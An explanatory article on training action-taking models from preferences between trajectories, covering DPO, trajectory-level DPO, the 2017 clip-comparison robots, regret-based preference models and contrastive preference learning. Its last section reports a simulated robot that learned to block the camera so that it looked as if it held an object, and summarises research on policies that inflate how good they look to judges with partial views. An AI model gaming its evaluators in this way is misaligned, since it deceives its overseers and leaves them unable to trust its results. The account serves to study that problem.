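# Training generative models of action on preferences between whole trajectories

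## Trajectories, preferences and policies that generate actions

Preference-based training fine-tunes a machine-learning model by comparing attempts at the same task. A judge picks the better of two attempts, and training then makes the model more likely to behave as it did in that one. The judge may be a person, another model or a program that checks the result. The method is familiar from chatbots, where the attempts are two written answers to one question. It also works for models that act, such as the controller of a robot arm or a coding assistant that edits files and runs tests. Such a model may make hundreds of choices before anyone can tell whether the attempt went well, so the judge often compares whole attempts.

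Training on preferences began with models that act. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes that its early applications were often control problems, and that the field grew out of asking whether simple preference signals could be enough to solve hard tasks. ChatGPT later made the technique famous. In language model training, Lambert now places it beside supervised fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right. Lambert associates preference tuning mainly with style and with tastes that are hard to quantify. For agents the division is less clear, because a preference between two attempts often reflects only that one succeeded and the other failed.

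### States, observations and histories

The Markov decision process is the standard description of acting over many steps. At each step, the agent takes an action and the environment moves from its current state to a new one with a certain transition probability. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The number of steps in a task is its horizon, written T. Many versions also include a reward, a number attached to each step or to the end result.

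An agent rarely has access to the full state and instead receives an observation, which may be partial or noisy. The textbook overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an agent in a maze that sees only what lies in front of it. An image of a door could come from many different places, and each place may call for a different move. The agent's earlier actions and observations help to tell those places apart. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) therefore requires a policy to be defined on the observable history instead of the state, because the agent has no other information.

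Language agents follow this rule almost literally. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024), the state at any step is the original question followed by everything the model has written and everything its tools have returned. Robot models often use less of the history. In *GRAPE*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) treat the latest camera image and the written instruction as sufficient for choosing the next action, but note that their method extends to models that also take in past frames.

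A policy is a model that gives a probability to each possible next action, given what the agent has observed so far. It is written $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history up to step t and $a_t$ is the action. A trajectory, written $\tau$, is the sequence of observations and actions from the start of a task to its end, and a segment is part of a trajectory. A rollout is a trajectory produced by running a policy in its environment. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses "trajectory" and "rollout" as synonyms, but the narrower sense of "rollout" is useful because many trajectories come from other sources. A demonstration, for instance, is a trajectory recorded from a person or another expert.

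The probability that a policy produces a particular trajectory is a product of the agent's choices and the environment's replies:

$$P_\pi(\tau) = P(o_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $o_0$ is the initial observation and $o_{t+1}$ is what the environment returns after action $a_t$. The factors $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ come from the model, and training can change them. The other factors come from the environment, and their values are usually unknown, which would be a serious obstacle if computing the training loss required them.

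### How models read observations and produce actions

A generative policy is built like the models that generate text or images, and it samples its actions. Chen, Ganguly and colleagues (2024) draw this parallel in *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning*. An image generator produces a picture that fits a given context, and a generative policy produces an action or a trajectory that fits a given task situation. Generative policies are attractive because they can represent varied behaviour. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generative Models in Decision Making* that classical policies usually output a single bell curve over actions, while the distribution of human actions often has several separate peaks, or modes. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a single bell curve fitted to their paths is centred on the obstacle. A generative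 policy can represent both routes and sample one of them.

Observations have to be converted into numbers before a policy can use them. A camera image passes through an encoder, a network that turns it into an embedding, which is a much shorter list of numbers that keeps the relevant content. Text needs less preparation. The instruction, the model's earlier actions and the environment's replies are joined in order into a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. *InterQ-RL* (2026) describes the usual way of tracking where each token came from, which is to mark it 1 if the policy generated it and 0 if it came from a tool or the environment. Tokens marked 0 stay in the context and influence later actions, but they are excluded from the training loss because the model should not be rewarded or penalized for text it did not generate.

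A text agent's action is a sequence of tokens, such as a line of reasoning followed by a command, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those tokens. Robot actions are continuous quantities, such as a change in the position of a gripper. A policy can round each quantity to one of a fixed number of bins, such as 256, and give each bin a token, so that a next-token model can generate robot actions the same way it generates text. Alternatively, a policy can generate the continuous values directly, often as an action chunk, which is a short series of future actions produced at once. Diffusion models do this by refining random noise step by step, and flow models do it by moving noise along a learned path.

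The kind of preference training described below uses the probability that a model assigns to its output. Next-token models give this probability exactly, but it isn't readily available for diffusion and flow models, which need a substitute.

### Where copying demonstrations falls short

The first policy usually comes from supervised fine-tuning, also called behaviour cloning when the examples are demonstrations. For each history in the data, training raises the probability of the action the expert took by minimising the sum of $-\log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)$ over all steps of all demonstrations. The method is simple and stable, and *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's trajectories as the prevailing approach for agents that use tools.

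The best-known weakness of imitation learning is that errors compound. The expert's data cover only the situations the expert gets into, so a copy that makes one small mistake may land in a situation where it has nothing to imitate, which makes another mistake more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the classic result that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's situations can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps when it runs by itself. The $T$ is squared because there are $T$ chances to go wrong, and each can spoil up to $T$ of the steps that follow. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, isolated errors would add up to an average of 0.1 mistakes per attempt, while the bound allows ten.

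Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act and has the expert label each situation it reached with the right action. The learner is then retrained on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. Mistakes can then grow linearly rather than quadratically, provided that the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes. This method requires the expert to be available throughout training.

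The quadratic figure is a worst case, and later theory has revised it both up and down. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed cloning with the logarithmic loss given above. They proved that the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy need not grow with the horizon, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range and the class of possible policies is not too complex and contains the expert's policy. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the gap between copy and expert did not widen as the tasks grew longer.

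Imitation can fail more severely when actions are continuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed control problems in which a smooth, deterministic imitation policy accumulates error exponentially in the horizon, even though the system damps small disturbances on its own. This result applies to any algorithm that learns only from demonstrations and returns a smooth, deterministic policy. More complex policies can avoid it. In their simulations, a diffusion policy drifted less than plain cloning, and executing chunks of four or eight actions reduced the drift further. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also help.

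Together, these results make compounding errors a stronger argument for going beyond imitation in robotics than in text, where actions are discrete and the logarithmic loss is already standard. In *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) still give compounding errors as their main reason for training text agents on preferences.

Other objections to pure imitation do not depend on the horizon. A model that imitates all of its data also reproduces the behaviour nobody wants. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the example of a coding assistant, which should know common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should write code like the rare good programmer in its training data. Zhang and colleagues observe that robot demonstrations come from experts with different aims, some careful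 and some fast, and that the data do not show which aim applied. They also note that cloning uses only successful attempts. Supervised fine-tuning therefore discards the information that failed attempts contain about how a task goes wrong.

Comparing a good attempt with a bad one addresses both of those complaints, because it favors one way of acting over another and makes use of failed attempts. The comparison helps with compounding errors mainly when the attempts are the policy's own rollouts, because only those rollouts contain the situations its mistakes lead to.

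### Turning comparisons into scores

To learn from comparisons, one needs an assumption about how they come about. Nearly all work in this area uses the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every trajectory has a hidden score r, and that the chance of preferring one trajectory to another grows with the difference between their scores:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

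The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it.

The scores can come from a reward model, a network that takes in a trajectory and outputs a number. Training it means choosing the parameters that make the observed preferences most probable, or equivalently that minimise the average of $-\log \sigma(r(\tau_w) - r(\tau_l))$ over the preference pairs, where $\tau_w$ is the preferred ("winning") trajectory and $\tau_l$ the rejected ("losing") one. The score can also reflect correctness rather than human taste. In one example from Xiong and colleagues, it is 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct and 0 otherwise.

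A policy that simply maximised a learned score would soon wander into behaviour on which the reward model had no data and gave meaningless numbers. The usual objective therefore contains a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big(r(\tau)\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's own rollouts. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model from which fine-tuning starts, normally the result of supervised fine-tuning. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this movement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues note that the penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

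In the single-step case, where the model reads a prompt x and gives one answer y, this problem has a solution that fits on one line:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference policy's probabilities by a factor that grows with the answer's score. Suppose there are two possible answers, equally likely under the reference policy, with scores 1 and 0. The better one then has probability 0.73 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.88 with $\beta = 0.5$. Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one, but it is a sum over every possible answer, which is infeasible to compute for text.

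Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced, avoids the sum by reading the equation backwards. Solved for the score, it becomes

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) is the same for both and disappears. What remains depends on nothing but the two policies, and it yields a loss for training the new policy $\pi$ directly:

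$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Each logarithm of a quotient, or log-ratio, is positive if the new policy makes the answer more likely than the reference policy did, and negative if it makes the answer less likely. In effect, the policy also serves as its own reward model.

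*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the loss rewards an improvement on the reference policy's odds, not merely a higher probability for the preferred answer. Suppose the reference gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.04, and training moves them to 0.02 and 0.03. The rejected answer is still more likely, but with $\beta = 1$ the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.32. Each update also has a weight, which is large when the implied scores rank the pair in the wrong order and small when they already separate it well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

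### The same loss for whole trajectories

For an agent, each side of the pair is a trajectory, and the log-ratio compares $P_\pi(\tau)$ with $P_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\tau)$. Both probabilities contain the environment's unknown factors. But these describe how the world responds to a given history and action, and the response is the same whichever policy took the action. They stand above and below the fraction line and cancel:

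$$\log \frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(\tau)} = \log \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)\,P(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t)} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

The probability of the initial observation cancels in the same way. To compute the sum, one feeds the recorded trajectory to both policies, reads off the probability each assigns to every action, and adds up the log-ratios, which requires no simulator of the environment.

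Trajectory-level DPO puts these sums into the DPO loss:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1} \log \frac{\pi(a_t^w \mid h_t^w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^w \mid h_t^w)} \;-\; \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1} \log \frac{\pi(a_t^l \mid h_t^l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^l \mid h_t^l)}\right)$$

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derived the formula for language models by treating every token as an action, and Zhang and colleagues use the same form for robot arms. The two trajectories must start from the same situation, for the same reason that two answers must share a prompt. They may differ in length, though some versions then correct for this. Because the objective is KL-penalised, the formula is exact only if the history fully determines the environment's replies.

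Take a pair of trajectories with three actions each.

| Trajectory | Action | Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the new policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | +0.182 |
| Preferred | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | +0.223 |
| Preferred | 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Rejected | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.223 |
| Rejected | 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.182 |
| Rejected | 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

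The log-ratios add up to +0.405 for the preferred trajectory and −0.405 for the rejected one. With $\beta = 1$ the difference is 0.811, and the sigmoid turns it into a modelled preference of 0.692. Before training, the new policy and the reference policy were identical, so every log-ratio was zero, the modelled preference was 0.5 and the loss was $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. The loss is now $-\log 0.692 = 0.368$. With $\beta = 0.1$ the same changes in probability would have reduced the loss only to 0.653, so with a small $\beta$ the policy has to move much further from the reference to reduce the loss by the same amount.

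The loss depends only on the gap between the sums, so sums of −0.200 and −1.011 would give the same loss of 0.368, even though the preferred trajectory would have become less likely than it was at the start. Small shifts also accumulate over a long task. If each of 100 actions becomes 2 per cent more likely, the whole sequence becomes about seven times more likely. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses the summed log-ratio to compare an agent before and after reinforcement learning. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the trained agent's individual actions remained plausible under the original policy.

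Each preference label covers a whole trajectory, and because the loss sums over actions, the update gives every action in the trajectory the same weight, whether or not it affected the outcome. Finding out which steps mattered is the problem of credit assignment, and *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) calls trajectory-level DPO coarse supervision for tasks with many turns. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, however, show that the log-ratio of each token can be read as a reward for that token, and argue that DPO therefore performs some credit assignment. When both trajectories begin with identical actions and observations, the terms for those steps cancel, so the training signal comes from the part where the trajectories differ. Within that part, distinguishing decisive steps from harmless ones takes many pairs, in which harmless steps appear in both preferred and rejected trajectories.

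### Two meanings of "reference", and two routes

A reference trajectory, which is easy to confuse with the reference policy, is a demonstration or a recorded event, such as a real drive through a junction, that someone compares with a generated trajectory. It can help to decide which of two rollouts counts as better, or serve as the preferred side of a pair. The reference policy is a model that supplies the denominators in the loss and is not used to judge which rollout is better. A training run can use both, and a policy can stay close to its reference policy while its rollouts differ widely from every reference trajectory.

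There are two ways to get from preferences to a better policy. The older one trains a reward model on the comparisons and then applies reinforcement learning. The policy produces new rollouts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of actions that led to high scores, while the KL penalty discourages large changes to the policy. Early work on simulated robots used this method, as did later work on a video-game character. The reward model can score any number of attempts that no judge has seen, but the procedure has more parts that can fail and needs fresh rollouts throughout. Zhang and colleagues consider it impractical for large robot models because of the resources the rollouts require and the difficulty of defining a reward.

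The direct method trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, using DPO or a related method. Most work of this kind on language agents and robot arms uses it. In a recent example, *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) trained a research agent on pairs of complete trajectories of thoughts, actions and observations, sampled from the supervised model. Preferences depended mainly on whether the final answer was correct. Rejected trajectories also had to reach a valid final answer, which excluded attempts that merely broke off.

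Direct training on a fixed set of trajectory pairs needs no environment, but the pairs become outdated because they show the mistakes of the policy that produced them, and after some training the policy makes different ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore train in rounds. In each round, they sample new trajectories from the current policy, rank them, pair the best with the worst and train again. This requires some of the sampling that direct training was meant to avoid.

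## Simulated robots trained on people's comparisons of short clips

The older way to learn from preferences is to fit a reward model to comparisons and then apply reinforcement learning. It took its modern form in 2017, when Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players that learned their goals only from people's choices between short video clips (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*). Earlier agents had also learned from comparisons, some between whole trajectories, but on much smaller problems, such as controlling four degrees of freedom, compared with dozens for the 2017 robots.

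Showing clips instead of whole trajectories reduced the human time needed for each comparison. Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier whole-trajectory studies, but used less than ten times as much human time.

### The training loop

The eight robot tasks ran in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and used robots such as a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". The policy was a neural network that took as input numbers describing the robot's body, such as positions and velocities, and output continuous motor commands. In the seven Atari games, the policy took screen images as input and output joystick moves. The policy started from random behaviour rather than demonstrations, so it had no reference policy to stay close to.

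Three processes ran in parallel. In the first, the policy acted in the simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to increase the total reward that the current reward model predicted. In the second, a program cut pairs of segments from the policy's rollouts and showed them to a person as clips lasting one to two seconds. The person picked the better clip, declared a tie or declined to compare them, and the program dropped only the pairs the person declined to compare. The third process kept refitting the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far. The two clips in a pair usually began from different states, and no demonstration served as a reference trajectory.

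The reward model gives each step a number, $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$, and the score of a clip is the sum over its steps. Writing $\xi$ for a segment, the Bradley-Terry model becomes

$$P(\xi^1 \succ \xi^2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \hat r(o_t^1, a_t^1) - \sum_t \hat r(o_t^2, a_t^2)\Big)$$

The person judges the clip as a whole, but the policy receives a reward at every step. The reward model therefore does some credit assignment, giving higher rewards to the kinds of steps that recur in preferred clips. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because they sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. They trained three reward models on different samples of the comparisons, averaged their outputs, and asked people about the pairs on which the three disagreed most. On some tasks this worked less well than choosing pairs at random. All three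 models learned from scratch, whereas later work on a video-game character built its reward model on a pretrained policy.

### What a few hundred comparisons achieved

The judges were mostly contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They took three to five seconds per comparison. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots nearly matched robots trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also used a synthetic judge, a program that always picks the clip with the higher true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on the ant task, where they did better, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer an upright robot. Each human result comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers judged the clips for two of the eight tasks, so the differences between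 tasks are less certain than the overall success.

Atari games were harder. After 5,500 human comparisons per game, the agents had improved on most games but often fell short of agents trained on the score. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the agent beat the comparable agent trained on the score. Random exploration rarely gets a car past its rivals, but the human judges rewarded any progress towards passing them.

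The method also produced behaviours for which no reward function existed. The hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the policy meanwhile accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, but the resulting flip was less elegant than the one learned from comparisons.

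When Christiano and colleagues collected all comparisons at the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys. As a policy learns, its occupancy measure, the distribution of states it visits, moves away from the states that the judges saw, and the reward model captures only part of the true reward in the new states. Performance also dropped sharply when the researchers replaced clips with single frames. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per comparison but less per frame. People needed some time to understand a scene however short the clip was, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which judging time grew in proportion to the clip.

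### What a person judges in a clip

The formula above assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher partial return, which is the sum of rewards within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, objected that this ignores the agent's situation at the start and end of the clip. They imagine one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall, which ends just before the crash, and another of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward, so the first clip has the higher partial return, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

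Their alternative is regret, which measures how far the actions fall short of optimal behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward an agent can expect from state s onward if it acts optimally, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the total it can expect if it first takes action a and then acts optimally. The difference $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is the optimal advantage. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. The regret of a segment adds up these shortfalls:

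$$\text{regret}(\xi) = \sum_t \big(V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big) = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

The regret model puts regret into the Bradley-Terry formula with the sign reversed, so the segment with less regret is more likely to be preferred.

Suppose an agent is ten steps from its goal and loses one point per step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. The first clip has no regret. In the second, the best possible total falls from −10 to −14, because the agent has lost two points and is now twelve steps from the goal. The second clip's regret is therefore 4, and the regret model gives the first clip a 98 per cent chance of being preferred.

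The two models also treat luck differently. Partial return ranks buying a winning lottery ticket above not buying one. Regret scores buying a winning ticket and buying a losing one the same, because both buyers made the same poor decision. The two models are equivalent when the environment has no randomness and both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task. Comparing whole attempts therefore removes much of the difference between them, if chance doesn't affect the outcome.

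Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited preferences based on regret always identify a reward function with the right optimal policies. Preferences based on partial return can fail to do so, and the simplest examples are tasks that can end at different times. Adding 2 to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between segments of equal length. But if the reward for each step was −1, it becomes +1, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Christiano and colleagues had avoided this problem by removing variable-length episodes, though they did so because the agent could have learned from the end of an episode that something had gone wrong.

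To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, in which reaching the destination earns 50 dollars and hitting a sheep costs 50 dollars. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.57 for the regret model, which means the typical probabilities assigned to the choice a person actually made were 0.50, 0.54 and 0.57. The regret model predicted choices better, but both models left most of the variation unexplained. Both led to near-optimal policies with large amounts of data, and the regret model did so more often with less data.

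*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) explains why the 2017 method worked even if people judge by regret, not by partial return as the method assumes. In that case, the reward model learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, which the training loop then treats as reward. This mistake is mostly harmless. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero and all others are negative, so the highest total an agent can collect is zero. It collects that by always taking the best action, so the optimal policies stay the same. Learning even becomes easier, because the long-term value of an action shows up in its immediate reward, much as the Enduro judges rewarded progress before any car had been passed. Approximation errors can still do damage, because the agent gains reward by circling a loop of states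 if the estimated advantages around it add up to more than zero.

Another response is to change how people judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025; RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback) tests different kinds of help for participants in the same delivery game. Displaying each segment's partial return or regret moved their choices significantly towards that measure, but doing this in practice would require already knowing the true reward. Teaching participants to calculate the measure also worked. The partial-return training carried over to an unfamiliar game, but the regret training did not, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to fatigue.

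Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted answers significantly towards partial return, while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" made no significant difference. These groups had only nine or ten people each. People trained in partial return followed it closely, but the reward functions learned from their answers in the original game did worse than those learned from the untrained group's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the identification problem described above.

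### Training the policy directly on regret

The regret model makes it possible to skip the reward model. The derivation by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, starts from maximum-entropy control, in which the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its actions varied:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \gamma^t \big(r(s_t, a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big)$$

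The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The best policy for this objective chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to one is $e^{V^*(s)/\alpha}$, where both values now include the bonus. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\alpha} = e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

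If two actions have $Q^*$ values of 2 and 1, and $\alpha = 1$, then $V^* = \log(e^2 + e^1) = 2.313$, the advantages are −0.313 and −1.313, and the policy's probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Anyone who knows the probabilities can calculate the advantages, and vice versa.

The regret model uses nothing but sums of advantages. Replacing each one with $\alpha \log \pi$ gives the loss of contrastive preference learning (CPL), where + marks the preferred segment and − the rejected one:

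$$L_{\mathrm{CPL}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t^+ \mid s_t^+) - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t^- \mid s_t^-)\Big)$$

This is supervised learning on a fixed dataset, with no reward model, value function or new rollouts. Hejna and colleagues proved that it recovers the optimal policy when given unlimited preferences generated by regret.

CPL's loss closely resembles trajectory-level DPO without the reference policy. If the objective penalises departures from a reference policy instead of rewarding varied actions, the log-probability becomes a log-ratio, and ordinary DPO is the special case in which segments are one step long and start in the same state. In DPO, the term $Z(x)$ cancels only because both answers share a prompt. CPL uses advantages, which already have the state's value subtracted, so it can compare segments that start in different states, as the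 2017 clips did. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) uses the log-ratio version and adds a label that marks each segment as safe or unsafe. Later work on traffic simulation extended the CPL loss to many agents at once.

CPL also remains valid when transitions are random. Leaving out the discount and the entropy bonus for simplicity, the reward in a segment plus the improvement in the agent's situation splits into two parts:

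$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^*(s_t, a_t) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big(r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

The last sum is luck, the gap between what happened after each action and what the agent could expect from it. It is zero unless the environment is random, in which case it affects any preference based on results. The policy's probabilities cannot represent luck because they describe only the choice of action. Trajectory-level DPO derived from total reward is therefore exact only if the history determines how the environment responds. Regret excludes luck by definition, and the link between advantage and log-probability holds in each state whatever the transition probabilities are. But because CPL relies on regret, it has to assume that judges ignore luck, and labels that record only whether an attempt succeeded are affected by it.

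### Limits and results of contrastive preference learning

The theorem assumes unlimited data. With a finite dataset, many policies reach the same loss, including some that favour actions absent from the data. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply the rejected segment's sum by a number between 0 and 1, which favours policies that give the recorded actions a high probability overall. They also begin training with behaviour cloning, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

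The segments in a pair must have equal length. With discrete actions, every log-probability is zero or negative, so extra steps can never raise a segment's score. If a policy gives each action a probability of 0.9, ten steps add up to −1.05 and twenty to −2.11, so the shorter segment scores higher just because it is shorter. This restriction matters little for clips of fixed length, but it is an obstacle for whole attempts, where a successful agent often finishes early. Scoring actions by their log-ratio to a reference policy eases the problem, since log-ratios start at zero and can have either sign. Long segments also need a lot of graphics memory, because the loss must process all their steps together.

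Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer. For each task, they trained a policy until it succeeded about half the time, recorded 2,500 rollouts and cut out segments of 64 steps. They labelled preferences between segments using regret estimates from an expert policy with a 100 per cent success rate, rather than human judgments.

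The baselines included supervised fine-tuning on the preferred segments and P-IQL, which learns a reward model and then applies reinforcement learning to the recorded data. When the policies read the simulator's state directly and each segment appeared in only one comparison (sparse comparisons), CPL beat the earlier methods on five of the six tasks. Comparing every segment with every other (dense comparisons) improved CPL further. When the policies used camera images, CPL and P-IQL performed about equally on most tasks with sparse comparisons, but with dense comparisons CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one. CPL used 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, while P-IQL used 9.6 million and took 16.5 hours. PPO did not consistently beat CPL, even after collecting 3.84 million additional steps of experience.

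These labels came from regret, so the tests measure how well CPL works when its assumption about the judge is correct. Four smaller tests each used 100 or 500 human preferences on recorded movements of simulated walkers and hoppers from the D4RL collection. *Preference Transformer*, an earlier method, uses a transformer as its reward model. Higher scores are better, and 100 is roughly expert level.

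| Recorded data | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium and expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL had one clear win and one clear loss. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walker replay preferences do not reflect regret, because one person made them by following preset rules. The evidence for CPL from human preferences is therefore much weaker than the evidence from synthetic ones, and it depends on how the person judging compares the clips.

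### When the judge sees only part of what happened

Both models of preference assume that the judge knows what happened in the clip. This assumption failed for one of the 2017 robots, which was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI reported that it instead learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the judges as if it was holding the object. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help judges estimate depth.

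A general analysis followed in Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the policy has access to the full state, while the judge sees only observations, forms a belief about which trajectory produced them, and prefers the one whose expected return under that belief is higher. Standard training then favours policies whose rollouts look good to the judge. Let $J$ be a policy's true average return and $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ the average return that the judge would estimate. The two differ by the judge's errors:

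$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

Here $E^+$ is the average amount by which the judge overestimates a rollout, and $E^-$ the average amount by which the judge underestimates one. Suppose training finds a policy that looks better than the best policy but is worse. Its $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is higher and its $J$ lower, so the gap between them must have grown. If each state always produces the same observation, then $E^+$ has risen, $E^-$ has fallen, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real performance to make a better impression. Both terms are defined only by the judge's errors, so the policy need not intend anything. The result also covers DPO, because removing the reward model doesn't let the judge see any more.

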